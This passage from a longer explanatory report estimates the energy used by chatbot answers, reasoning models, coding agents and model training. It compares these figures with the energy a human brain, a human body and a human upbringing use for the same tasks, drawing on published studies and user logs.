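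Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot, from July 2026, is higher than most of these medians partly because it also covers development.

### What happened to the 3 Wh estimate

Many articles still repeat a 2023 estimate that a ChatGPT request uses about 3 Wh. Alex de Vries, who made the estimate, assumed a model with 175 billion parameters running on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. Oviedo and colleagues object that he ignored batching and the specialised software that companies use to run models. They find that estimates that ignore these factors are typically 4 to 20 times too high.

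Batching alone, which means processing several requests together, can greatly reduce the energy used per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of the same model, Llama 3.1 70B. Energy per prompt was about six times as high in the benchmark that ran one request at a time as in the one that simulated a busy service.

De Vries's estimate of 3 Wh may have been close when he published it. Google reports that the energy of its median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. The lower estimates therefore reflect more efficient chatbots as well as better methods. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh for ChatGPT by assuming newer chips and a model that uses about 100 billion parameters per token.

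### Reasoning multiplies the tokens

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step uses energy even if the user doesn't see it. Oviedo and colleagues assume a median of 5,000 output tokens per query to these models and estimate 3.91 Wh per query, 13 times the standard figure. They estimate 10.6 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model. If one query in ten were this long, the energy for a billion queries would more than double, to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

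Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, gave the same model maths problems with its reasoning ("thinking") mode on and off. On competition problems, thinking raised the output from about 6,000 to 10,500 tokens. The energy per token changed by less than 1%, so total energy use rose roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

More steps can still save energy if they let a smaller model replace a larger one. In *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*, Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini solve maths problems, criticise its solutions and revise them. The three passes raised its accuracy from 44% to 59% and its estimated energy use from 0.22 to 0.62 Wh. The larger GPT-4.1 scored 60% in one pass but used 0.97 Wh. A fourth and fifth pass used more energy and brought no clear improvement.

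### TokWatt puts 134 estimates on one boundary

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates from 13 sources and converts them to cover the same energy use. The converted estimates include the server and the building's cooling and power losses, but not idle machines or the manufacture of the hardware.

To convert the estimates, Bahi multiplies those that cover only accelerators by 1.72, the ratio of Google's full figure to its accelerator figure, and those that cover the whole server but not the building by 1.13. The 1.72 multiplier is slightly too high because Google's full figure includes idle machines, which Bahi wants to leave out. Without them, it would be about 1.55. The difference hardly matters, because only three estimates needed this multiplier and 110 needed no adjustment.

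For each task, Bahi then selected the most comparable estimates and took their median.

| Task | Reference value, Wh | Range, Wh | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 estimates |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3 estimates |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 estimates |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 estimates, 9 from one study |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 estimates |
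| Task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | One user's log |
| Coding-agent session | 321 | 41–1,200 | Two users' logs |
| Developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | Two users' logs |

The chat figure is the most reliable. Five estimates for ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini answers, or for a typical large model, lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The median that Bahi reports is Altman's 0.34 Wh. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what that figure includes, but replacing it with either neighbouring estimate would change little.

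The energy estimates for agent tasks are much less reliable than those for single answers, but they matter more. In Bahi's example, a day's use of twenty short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task takes 176 Wh, and the agent task accounts for 85% of it.

### What an agent does with three million tokens

The 150 Wh figure for a delegated task comes from *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink by Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe. He analysed eight weeks of his own work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, about 12 per prompt, and the model processed 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh.

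Only about 0.4% of those tokens were text the model wrote. Another 96% were text it had already processed. Each time an agent runs a command or opens a file, the model has to process the whole history of the job again before choosing the next step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history is only 100,000 tokens long after 50 steps, but the model has processed 2.55 million tokens in total (2,000 + 4,000 + 6,000 and so on up to 100,000). That is close to the average for Hausfather's prompts, which was nearly 3 million.

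Servers cache the intermediate results from earlier steps, so rereading text takes much less energy than reading new text. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less. Hausfather assumed that rereading takes 10% as much energy, because AI companies charge 10% as much for it.

The table below applies energy factors from Simon Couch, who analysed his own use of Claude Code in January 2026, to Hausfather's tokens.

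| Tokens | Millions | Wh per million | Total, kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread from the cache | 3,070 | 39 | 120 |
| New input | 115 | 390 | 45 |
| Output | 13 | 1,950 | 25 |
| All | 3,200 | | 190 |

Rereading accounts for nearly two-thirds of the energy in this calculation, even at a tenth of the energy per token of new input. If rereading took 1% as much energy per token as new input, the total would fall to about 80 kilowatt-hours, and at 25% it would rise to about 370.

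Couch's figure for new input is plausible. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs about 2 × 10^17 operations to read a million tokens. At the efficiency of an H100 in a data centre, that takes 120 to 240 Wh, plus additional energy to compare each token with all the earlier ones.

Couch's median session used 41 Wh and Hausfather's about 600 Wh, because Hausfather's processed about 17 times as many tokens, often with several agents working in parallel. Their estimates of energy use per million tokens are similar, at 69 and 60 Wh respectively. Bahi's reference value of 321 Wh per session is just the midpoint between a moderate user and a very heavy one.

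Token counts can also be misleading. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) compares the measured energy use of three coding systems, and the one that processed the fewest tokens used the most energy.

### Waiting chips and missing batches

Luo and colleagues measured an agent's energy use directly instead of inferring it from tokens. They ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a server with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, and gave it 50 tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real faults in open-source software.

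The agent used 58 joules for each token it wrote. When the same server answered ordinary chat prompts at full load, it used 0.92 joules per token, 63 times less.

Most of that gap comes from the lack of batching. The agent ran alone on the server, while the chat test handled up to about 20 requests at once. The server used 30 joules per token even when it worked on a single maths problem, with no tools and no long history. Running one request at a time therefore explains a factor of about 32, and the features specific to agent work explain a further factor of about 2.

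Two of those features are the growing history, which made later steps take longer, and the time an agent spends on tools. While the agent ran commands and tests, the two GPUs were almost idle but still drew about 150 W together, compared with 800 W when the model was generating text. The server's ordinary processors kept working throughout. Over the whole test, the GPUs used only 56% of the server's energy, so metering only the GPUs would have missed the other 44%.

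A company with many customers can fill those gaps with other people's requests. The agent in this experiment used 830 Wh and wrote about 51,000 tokens per task. At the full-load rate, those tokens would take 13 Wh, or about 26 Wh if doubled to allow for the long history and the tools. The 63-fold figure therefore describes an agent on a private server well, but is a poor guide to one in a large data centre.

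### The same kind of task on different machines

Other researchers have used SWE-bench too, so their results can be roughly compared. Ruf and colleagues estimated the energy use of three commercial models from the number of tokens they generated. In *AgentStop* (2026), a failed attempt by a small model on a consumer device used about 3 Wh over as many as 50 to 60 calls.

| Model and setting | Wh per attempt | Tasks solved | What the energy figure covers |
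|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, private server | 830 | Not reported | Whole server, measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6, commercial service | 42 | 69% | Output tokens only, estimated |
| GPT-5.3-codex, commercial service | 29 | 81% | Output tokens only, estimated |
| GPT-4.1-mini, commercial service | 2.3 | 25% | Output tokens only, estimated |
| Small open model, consumer device | 3 | 19% | Failed attempts, measured |

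The commercial figures are too low, because more than 99% of the tokens in those runs were input, which Ruf and colleagues didn't count. Their ranking of the two strongest models also depends on their assumption that each Claude Opus 4.6 token took nearly three times the energy of a GPT-5.3-codex token, since Claude wrote only about half as many tokens.

Panigrahy and Tyagi (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, argue for dividing an agent's total energy use by the number of goals it achieves, because one goal can involve many calls and retries, and failed attempts use energy too. On that basis, GPT-4.1-mini's energy use rises from 2.3 Wh per attempt to about 9 Wh per solved task, while GPT-5.3-codex's rises only from 29 to 36 Wh. GPT-4.1-mini still uses less energy per solved task, but it can't solve most of the tasks.

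These tests are consistent with Hausfather's estimate of 150 Wh. A benchmark task is one well-defined repair, whereas his prompts included large data analyses, and his estimate also includes the energy used to process the input.

### What companies keep to themselves

No AI company has published figures comparing the energy use of its models, according to Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026). Anthropic has published no energy figure per prompt or per token, so Hausfather's estimate lacks its most important input. The French company Mistral has published emissions and water use for a typical response, but not energy use. In 2026 Google was still citing its analysis from May 2025, with a note that nobody had independently verified it.

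The largest gap in published energy data is for agents. According to Bahi, no provider has published energy measurements for its leading agent or video systems, and none discloses how much energy rereading cached text uses.

Outside researchers estimate the energy use of closed models by testing open ones. For Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, researchers ran more than 425 million tokens through open models on known hardware, then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar performance. They estimate that larger models such as Anthropic's Opus use nearly four times as much energy as smaller ones such as Haiku. The group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, told Heatmap News he hoped companies that disagreed with the estimates would use data to prove them wrong.

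Even full disclosure of energy per prompt would now be of limited use. Mytton points out in *Energy use of AI inference* that a short answer and a long coding session both count as one query, and he expects energy per completed task to replace energy per prompt.

### How fast energy per task is falling

The energy needed for a given AI task is falling much faster than chip efficiency is rising. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that this energy has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while the efficiency of leading AI chips rises by about 40% a year.

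Google's energy use per prompt fell 33-fold, and Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The model improvements include using only a fraction of the parameters for each token and training small models to imitate large ones. The comparison isn't strictly for a fixed task, because both the models and the questions people asked changed during the year.

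Oviedo and colleagues expect a further 8- to 20-fold reduction from methods that companies already use or will soon adopt. In their optimistic case, better models contribute a factor of 4, better serving software 2.5 and better hardware 2.

If energy per task kept falling tenfold a year, then in under three years a job that takes an agent 150 Wh today would use no more energy than a short chat answer does now. Total energy use could still rise, because as agents become cheaper and more capable, people give them bigger jobs. Hausfather notes that AI chips have become about 150 times as efficient since 2016, but that AI now uses far more electricity.

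## Does a person use less energy than AI for the same task?

AI now uses less energy than a human brain to write a page of ordinary text. On competition maths problems and long professional tasks, the two are usually within about a factor of ten, and either can use less. These comparisons count all the energy the brain uses during the task. Counting the person's whole body instead would multiply the human figure by five, while counting only the extra energy that concentrating takes would divide it by about twenty.

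### Energy per word

People converse at about 200 words a minute. For a 20-watt brain, that comes to

20 joules per second × 60 seconds ÷ 200 words = 6 joules per word.

Most people speak at between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives a range of 4 to 12 joules.

Olin-Ammentorp compared this figure with the energy use of 12 language models from a public benchmark, running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs. He assumed two tokens per word and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than people do. On that assumption, a model uses less energy per word than the average speaker if it uses less than 3 joules per token.

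That result depends on batching. In the earlier batching example, the H100 used 7.5 joules per word when it served one user, slightly more than a speaker uses. When it served 100 users at once, it used 0.12 joules per word, about a fiftieth as much as a speaker.

The benchmark also metered only the GPUs, and commercial chatbots often use larger models. Microsoft estimates that a larger model uses 1,120 joules for a 300-token answer, or about 7.5 joules per word. Because that estimate includes the server and the building, the fair comparison is with the speaker's whole body. At 100 W, the body uses 30 joules per word, which is still more than the AI uses, but only four times as much.

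Reasoning models can use more energy than a person for the same task because they generate hidden intermediate steps. If a typical reasoning query takes 3.91 Wh, or about 14,000 joules, a visible answer of 150 words takes 94 joules per word. A brain uses 14,000 joules in about 12 minutes, so a person who could think through and answer the question in less time would use less energy.

Olin-Ammentorp concedes that words are an imperfect measure, since thought may not need language. But he notes that speech conveys about ten bits a second, and that people process information at a similar rate when they solve a Rubik's cube or play video games.

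### Energy per maths problem

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, has 15 questions and lasts three hours. A contestant's brain uses 20 W, which comes to 4 Wh per question (20 W × 3 hours ÷ 15 questions). The whole body uses 20 Wh per question.

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured how much energy GPUs used while 86 publicly downloadable models took seven tests, including 60 AIME problems. Among models that scored above 80% on AIME, each correct answer took 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and hardware.

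Those figures are for correct answers, while the 4 Wh covers every question the contestant attempts. They also leave out the energy used by the rest of the server and the building. Yang and Armour say including it would multiply the energy by about 1.7 in Google's data centres. The table corrects for both differences.

| Energy per correct answer, Wh | Brain or GPU alone | Whole body or data centre |
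|---|---|---|
| Contestant who gets 12 of 15 right | 5 | 25 |
| Contestant who gets 5 of 15 right | 12 | 60 |
| Most efficient model above 80% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Least efficient model above 80% | 50 | 85 |

The most efficient model uses less energy than even the strong contestant, and the least efficient uses more than the weak one. The choice of model therefore affects energy use more here than the choice between a person and a machine. Across all seven tests, one model scored slightly higher than another while using 1/27 as much energy. Turning on a model's reasoning mode multiplied its energy use by about 3.7 on average, and the accuracy gain varied a lot between model families.

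Yang and Armour also kept the GPUs supplied with more requests than they could handle at once. A student running the same model alone on a home computer would use considerably more energy per answer.

### Energy per working day

In an eight-hour working day, a brain uses 160 Wh and a whole body about 800 Wh. A coding agent can use more than either. Simon Couch estimated that his use of Claude Code took about 1,300 Wh a day. Hunner (2026) calculates that this is 3.7% of the average American's daily electricity use. Zeke Hausfather's heavier use averaged about 3,000 Wh a day.

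Both men kept working while the agents ran, so we can't tell much about efficiency from these figures without estimating how much work the agents did. A brain would take 65 hours to use 1,300 Wh, and a whole body would take 13 hours. Couch's agents were therefore more efficient than a programmer's whole body if they did more than 13 hours of a programmer's work each day, and more efficient than the brain alone if they did more than 65 hours.

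Single tasks are easier to compare. The 150 Wh that Bahi gives for a task delegated to a coding agent would run a brain for seven and a half hours or a whole body for an hour and a half. Many programming tasks take a person somewhere between those two times, so whether the person or the agent uses less energy depends on whether the comparison counts only the brain or the whole body.

OpenAI's GDPval, a test of tasks from many professions, allows a rough comparison for other office work. A typical task takes a person about 404 minutes, during which the brain uses 135 Wh and the whole body about 670 Wh. If an AI agent needs 75,000 to 600,000 tokens for the task, it might use 50 to 500 Wh. That is between about a third of the brain's energy and nearly four times as much, but even the upper estimate is less than the body's energy.

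The estimate of the agent's energy use is weak. It implies about 670 to 830 Wh per million tokens, more than ten times the average in Hausfather's logs, where nearly all the tokens were text the model had already processed. If GDPval tasks have a similar share of such tokens, the agent would use less than 40 Wh, much less than the brain.

The energy an AI agent uses on a repair in SWE-bench, the software test from the previous section, depends heavily on whether it shares a server. A programmer who took an hour over a repair would use 20 Wh in the brain, or 100 Wh in the whole body. An agent with a server to itself used 830 Wh per attempt, while the same agent in a busy data centre might use about 26 Wh. Researchers used public records of programming effort to compare coding with and without a language model, and found AI worse. That could easily happen if the model needed many attempts or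 ran without batching.

### Writing a page and drawing a picture

The best-known published comparison measures greenhouse gas emissions instead of energy. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) reported in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page of text and 310 to 2,900 times less per image.

The estimate for the human writer starts with the average American's total emissions, about 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour. It assumes a writing speed of 300 words an hour, which a magazine for writers attributed to Mark Twain. At that speed, a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes and accounts for 1,400 grams of emissions. For a resident of India, whose emissions are much lower, the figure is 180 grams.

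The estimate for ChatGPT's emissions was 2.2 grams per query. This combined an informal estimate of 0.38 grams for answering the query with 1.84 grams as its share of the emissions from training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and answered ten million queries a day.

Tomlinson and colleagues report higher ratios for text than these figures give. Dividing 1,400 grams by 2.2 gives about 640, but they report 1,100. Their ratios for images match their inputs. They divided the average price of an illustration, $200, by an illustrator's average hourly pay of $62.50 to get 3.2 hours of work. An American emits 5,500 grams in that time, while the AI systems emitted about 2 grams per image.

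AI still uses far less energy than a person when these comparisons leave out the person's home, car and holidays. The table combines working times from Tomlinson and colleagues with Bahi's more recent figures for AI.

| Energy, Wh | Brain | Whole body | The person's laptop at 75 W | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 250-word page | 17 | 83 | 63 | 0.34 |
| One illustration | 64 | 320 | 240 | 1.2 |

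In both cases the brain uses about 50 times as much energy as the AI. At 300 words an hour, a writer's brain uses 240 joules per word, 40 times as much as in conversation, because planning and revising make writing far slower than talking.

The laptop alone would use more than the AI, even if 75 W is too high for word processing. At 10 W, it would use about 8 Wh for the page, more than 20 times the energy of a short chatbot answer.

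### What the critics objected to

Stefan Pauliuk criticised the study in *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, a post on the website of the International Society for Industrial Ecology. LCA stands for life-cycle assessment, a method for adding up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Pauliuk expected AI to do much better than people per page, but he argued that the study's method was too poor to show by how much.

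He objected most strongly to dividing a person's yearly emissions by the hours in a year. Those emissions include holiday travel, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing a page. He would have counted the writer's food and the office space they used.

Pauliuk also pointed out that people rarely use a chatbot's first answer. They ask for several versions and pick one, whereas a human writing speed measured over a long period already includes corrections and false starts. By the figures in the table, though, the AI would have to write about 50 drafts of a page to use as much energy as the writer's brain.

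His other objections were that human and machine text may differ in quality, and that the study left out parts of the AI system, such as memory, network switches, cooling and buildings. Bahi's figures include the server and the building's overheads, which answers most of the second objection. The first is harder to answer, because an unusable page isn't equivalent to a good one, regardless of the energy used to produce each.

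Three of the study's four authors contributed to a follow-up, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024), which used a much lower figure for human energy use. It counted only the electricity an average American uses at home, 4,437 kWh a year, or 0.85 kWh over the 1.67 hours it takes to write a 500-word page. Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, would use an estimated 0.020 kWh for the page, 44 times less. For a resident of India, the ratio was 3.4.

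The study's figure of 20 Wh for AI now looks high. Bahi gives 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 2.3 Wh for an answer of about 1,000 tokens. In the study with the 20 Wh figure, a much smaller model, Gemma-2B-it, used 0.24 Wh for the page.

Ren and colleagues argued that a job's environmental impact should include a share of the impact of the worker's whole life, just as a salary pays for part of a person's life and not only for the calories burned while typing.

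This method is a reasonable way to divide up responsibility for emissions, but it doesn't measure the efficiency of a brain. If an American and an Indian write equally good pages in the same time, the American still uses 13 times as much energy by this method.

*MADP* (2026), a more recent paper on a system of AI agents for processing invoices, comes close to the comparison Pauliuk wanted. It allows each office worker 10 square metres of floor space, which uses 160 kWh per square metre a year. Over 220 eight-hour working days, that averages about 0.9 kilowatts during working hours. The average American's home electricity use is about 0.5 kilowatts, so counting only the office doesn't necessarily lower the estimate for the human.

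The table applies all these methods to the same 500-word page and compares each result with the 20 Wh estimate for Llama-3-70B.

| What counts as the writer's energy | Wh per page | Compared with Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra brain energy for concentrating, about 1 W | 1.7 | 0.09 times |
| Brain, 20 W | 33 | 1.7 times |
| Home electricity, India | 66 | 3.4 times |
| Whole body, 100 W | 167 | 8.5 times |
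| Home electricity, United States | 850 | 44 times |
| Office space | 1,500 | 78 times |
| All energy use per person, United States | 17,000 | 860 times |

The results differ by a factor of 10,000, although the person, the page and the model stay the same.

### Does the person stop using energy?

When AI takes over a task, the person who used to do it still uses energy to stay alive. Concentrating adds little to the brain's power use, so handing over an hour of hard thinking saves only about 1 Wh of brain energy.

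Counting only the extra energy the brain uses for a task, people use less energy than AI on almost every task that takes many tokens. A person uses about 0.2 Wh of extra brain energy on an AIME question, compared with at least 1.5 Wh for a model. The seven-hour GDPval task takes a person about 7 Wh, compared with perhaps 50 to 500 Wh for an agent. Short pieces of writing are an exception. A chatbot can write a 250-word page for 0.34 Wh, while a person uses about 0.8 Wh.

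Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The brain's full 20 W is appropriate for comparing a brain and a data centre as machines for doing work. A prediction of whether the world will use more energy if AI does a task should count only the energy use that would change. That excludes the person's food and home heating, which are needed either way, while the AI's electricity is mostly additional.

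Some human energy use does change when AI takes over a task. The writer's laptop can stay off, and a worker who no longer commutes uses less fuel. Office energy use falls only if the company gives up the space, because heating a room takes about as much energy with nine people in it as with ten. These savings can be larger than any change in the brain's energy use.

How people use the time AI saves them can affect total energy use more than whether a person or AI does the task. A 10-kilometre drive in a petrol car uses roughly 6 kWh of fuel, more energy than 17,000 short chatbot answers. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that freed time may lead to new environmental harm, but leave it out of their totals.

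### Failed attempts and human checking

Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, give a formula for how much failed attempts add to the energy of each completed task. If a fraction p of attempts succeed,

energy per completed task = energy of a success + energy of a failure × (1 − p)/p.

When half the attempts succeed, each success also pays for one failure. When a quarter succeed, it pays for three.

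Energy per token can be misleading because a model that uses less energy per token may need more tokens to finish a task. In experiments with two versions of a model, one stored each parameter in about 4 bits and the other in about 8. On a database task, the 4-bit version used 14% less energy per token but needed 59% more tokens, and it used 29% more energy per completed task.

The comparison should also include the energy people use while checking the AI's work. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, while an AI agent uses 150 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time. If a person spends half an hour checking each attempt, each completed job takes, on average, two attempts and an hour of checking.

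| Energy per completed job, Wh | Brain only | Whole body |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 80 | 400 |
| Agent with human checking, 50% success | 320 | 400 |
| Agent with human checking, 90% success | 178 | 222 |

At a 50% success rate, the agent uses as much energy as the person's whole body and four times as much as the brain alone. The calculation assumes the person always succeeds. Accounting for human mistakes with the same formula would raise the figures in the first row.

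Checking the AI's work matters even more when the human total includes office energy or lifestyle emissions. By Tomlinson and colleagues' method, an American who spends a minute typing a prompt accounts for about 30 grams of emissions, roughly 15 times as much as the AI's answer. *MADP* gives an office example with 100,000 invoices a year and assumes 0.75 Wh per AI query, including data-centre overheads. At one query per invoice, the AI would use 75 kWh a year, but if people had to review a tenth of the invoices for five minutes each, their office space would use about 760 kWh.

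All such comparisons are less meaningful when the results differ in quality. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that when AI can't do a task, the energy it needs for that task is effectively infinite. The same applies to a person who couldn't solve an AIME question however long they had.

### Work that nobody would have done

Much of what people ask AI to do would not otherwise be done. Few people would pay an illustrator to draw a joke for a group chat, or a programmer to try five versions of a chart. Because these requests don't replace human work, they add to total energy use, even if each one uses little.

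In economics, a rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency lowers the price of using something and people use more of it as a result. William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that computing has followed the same pattern and predicts that developers will apply future efficiency gains to longer reasoning and wider use.

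*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that replacing human labour with AI lowers the energy used per unit of economic output, but that the lower cost raises total demand. AI could therefore use much less energy per page than a person while overall energy use still rises.

The amount of extra use that would cancel the AI's advantage depends on what the AI replaces. If a chatbot writes a page that a person would have spent 50 minutes writing on a 75-watt laptop, it saves about 62 Wh. Generating about 180 more pages that nobody would otherwise have written would cancel that saving.

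## How does training a model compare with raising a person?

Comparing the energy of single tasks leaves out the energy it took to learn them. Sam Altman of OpenAI raised this point in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when an interviewer asked about AI's electricity use. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, citing "20 years of life" and all the food a person eats in that time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* that Altman then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived.

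Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a trained model uses to answer it, and that by this measure AI had probably already caught up in energy efficiency. This comparison leaves out training for both, so the food a person eats over 20 years of growing up should count only if the energy used to train the model counts too.

Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist at the software company Zoho, responded that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). Matteo Wong of The Atlantic made the same objection in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026), reprinted by Kritik Bakış. He also argued that the brain uses much less energy than a chatbot on simple questions, and that the real concern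 is climate change, which is caused by burning fuel, not by human evolution.

Wong is right about questions that a person can answer in under a minute, because a brain takes about a minute to use the 0.34 Wh that a chatbot uses for a short answer. But he and Vembu object mainly over values, and energy figures can't settle that objection because parents don't raise children to get questions answered.

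### Twenty years of food

Over 20 years, or about 175,000 hours, a 20-watt brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) and a 100-watt body uses 17.5 MWh. The figure for the body is slightly high because small children use less than 100 W.

Raising a person takes far more energy if the total includes heating, transport and everything else a modern life requires. Americans use about 81 MWh each per year, based on the national totals that Epoch AI uses for comparison. Over 20 years that is about 1,600 MWh, more than 90 times the energy the body uses over the same period.

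### Estimating the energy of a training run

AI companies rarely publish the energy used in training, so researchers estimate it from the number of chips, the power each one draws and the time they run. For Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, Epoch AI started with 246 million hours of H100 use. An H100 draws up to 700 W. Other equipment in the computing cluster multiplies that by 2.03, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.2. Average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak, so the total is

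246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kWh, or 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The number of chip-hours is the least certain input. Epoch AI inferred it from what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and from xAI's often vague statements about how much the company had scaled up.

The result is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, which works out to 0.45 trillion operations per joule. That is close to the 0.46 trillion calculated earlier for an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic in a data centre, and about twice the figure for 16-bit arithmetic. But this is only a weak check, because the FLOP estimate depends on the same statements from xAI.

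No company has published an energy figure for its largest training runs of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the largest runs draw more than 100 megawatts, and their power needs have grown 2.2-fold a year. A run that drew 300 megawatts for three months would use about 650 GWh, roughly double Grok 4's total. The table uses 650 GWh as a guess for 2026 and, for GPT-3, the estimate of just over 1,000 MWh quoted at the start.

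| Training run | Energy, MWh | 20-year upbringings, brain only | 20-year upbringings, whole body | 20 years of an American's total energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 1,000 | 290 | 57 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 310,000 | 88,000 | 18,000 | 190 |
| Large run, 2026 (assumed) | 650,000 | 185,000 | 37,000 | 400 |

Training GPT-3 took less energy than the average American uses by age 20. Training Grok 4 took as much energy as 18,000 people get from food in their first 20 years.

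### Experiments and failed runs

The final training run is a small part of developing a model. Companies also run experiments, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%.

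If xAI's share fell in the same range, developing Grok 4 would have taken between 1,400 and 3,200 GWh. This estimate is probably too high, because the percentages are based on spending rather than energy use. Chips rented for experiments spend more time idle, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one but draws less power.

Human learning has similar overheads. Teachers need food and classrooms need heating, and many students train for a profession they never enter. A comparison that includes a company's failed experiments should include these too.

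### One education serves one mind

A company can spread the energy of a training run over everyone who uses the model. The table shows the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 divided by the number of questions a model might answer before its maker replaces it.

| Questions answered | Training energy per question | Time a brain takes to use that much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 310 kWh | 1.8 years |
| 1 billion | 310 Wh | 15.5 hours |
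| 1 trillion | 0.31 Wh | 56 seconds |

The most popular chatbots probably reach the bottom row. ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If each sent 20 messages a week, that would be about a trillion messages a year.

The comparison is similar when all R&D is included. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, and that the company split its computing about evenly between R&D and serving users. Dividing the R&D energy among all the answers served would therefore roughly double the energy of each one, from about 0.3 to 0.6 Wh. The R&D used at most about 5,000 GWh that year, or 5 kWh for each of a billion users, which is as much as a person's body uses in two days.

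The energy used to raise a person can be spread only over that person's own work. Someone who works 1,760 hours a year for 40 years works about 70,000 hours in total. Spread over those hours, 17.5 MWh comes to 250 Wh per hour worked, which is two and a half times what the body uses in that hour.

On this basis, a model that took 310 GWh to train breaks even once it has done work that would take educated people 1.2 billion hours. This counts only the energy used for learning, not for doing the work. With a billion users, the model would need to do the equivalent of about an hour and a quarter of human work for each user before its maker replaced it. Counting all of OpenAI's R&D for 2025 raises that to about 20 hours per user.

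A model with few users is much less energy-efficient in this comparison. If a company trained a model of the same size for 10,000 employees and replaced it after a year, then to match the energy efficiency of raising a person, the model would have to do the work of about 70 full-time people for each employee.

The calculation counts the energy used to raise a person as part of the energy needed for their job, which favors AI. Children need food whether or not they later write software, so a company that chooses a model over an employee saves none of the 17.5 MWh.

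### Should evolution count?

Counting the 100 billion ancestors Altman mentioned would add about 2.6 million terawatt-hours to the human total, if each lived for 30 years on 100 W. That is more than 8 million times the energy used to train Grok 4.

Attributing all of this energy to one person makes little sense, because the same ancestors also produced everyone else. If the energy used in a training run can be divided among a billion users, the energy used in evolution can be divided among the 8 billion people now alive. Each person's share would be about 330 MWh, and would shrink as more people were born. The starting point is also arbitrary. Neurons are hundreds of millions of years older than humans, so a full account of the brain's evolution would have to include fish and worms.

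Most of that energy went into keeping people warm and moving, not into designing brains. Nearly everything they learned died with them unless they taught it to someone. Evolution passes on only the genome and a few chemical marks on the DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes. The low estimate of the brain's storage capacity is 59 terabytes, about 76,000 times as much, so the genome can't specify the strength of each synapse.

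The genome can specify how to build a brain that learns well. It determines the types of neurons, the rough plan of their connections, the rules by which synapses change, and drives such as hunger and curiosity. It doesn't contain knowledge of French or algebra. A baby learns whichever language the people nearby speak.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more careful version of the evolution argument in *Dario Amodei*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A language model starts with random parameters, while a newborn's brain already has regions connected to its senses and muscles. Amodei therefore suggested that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, lies between human learning and human evolution.

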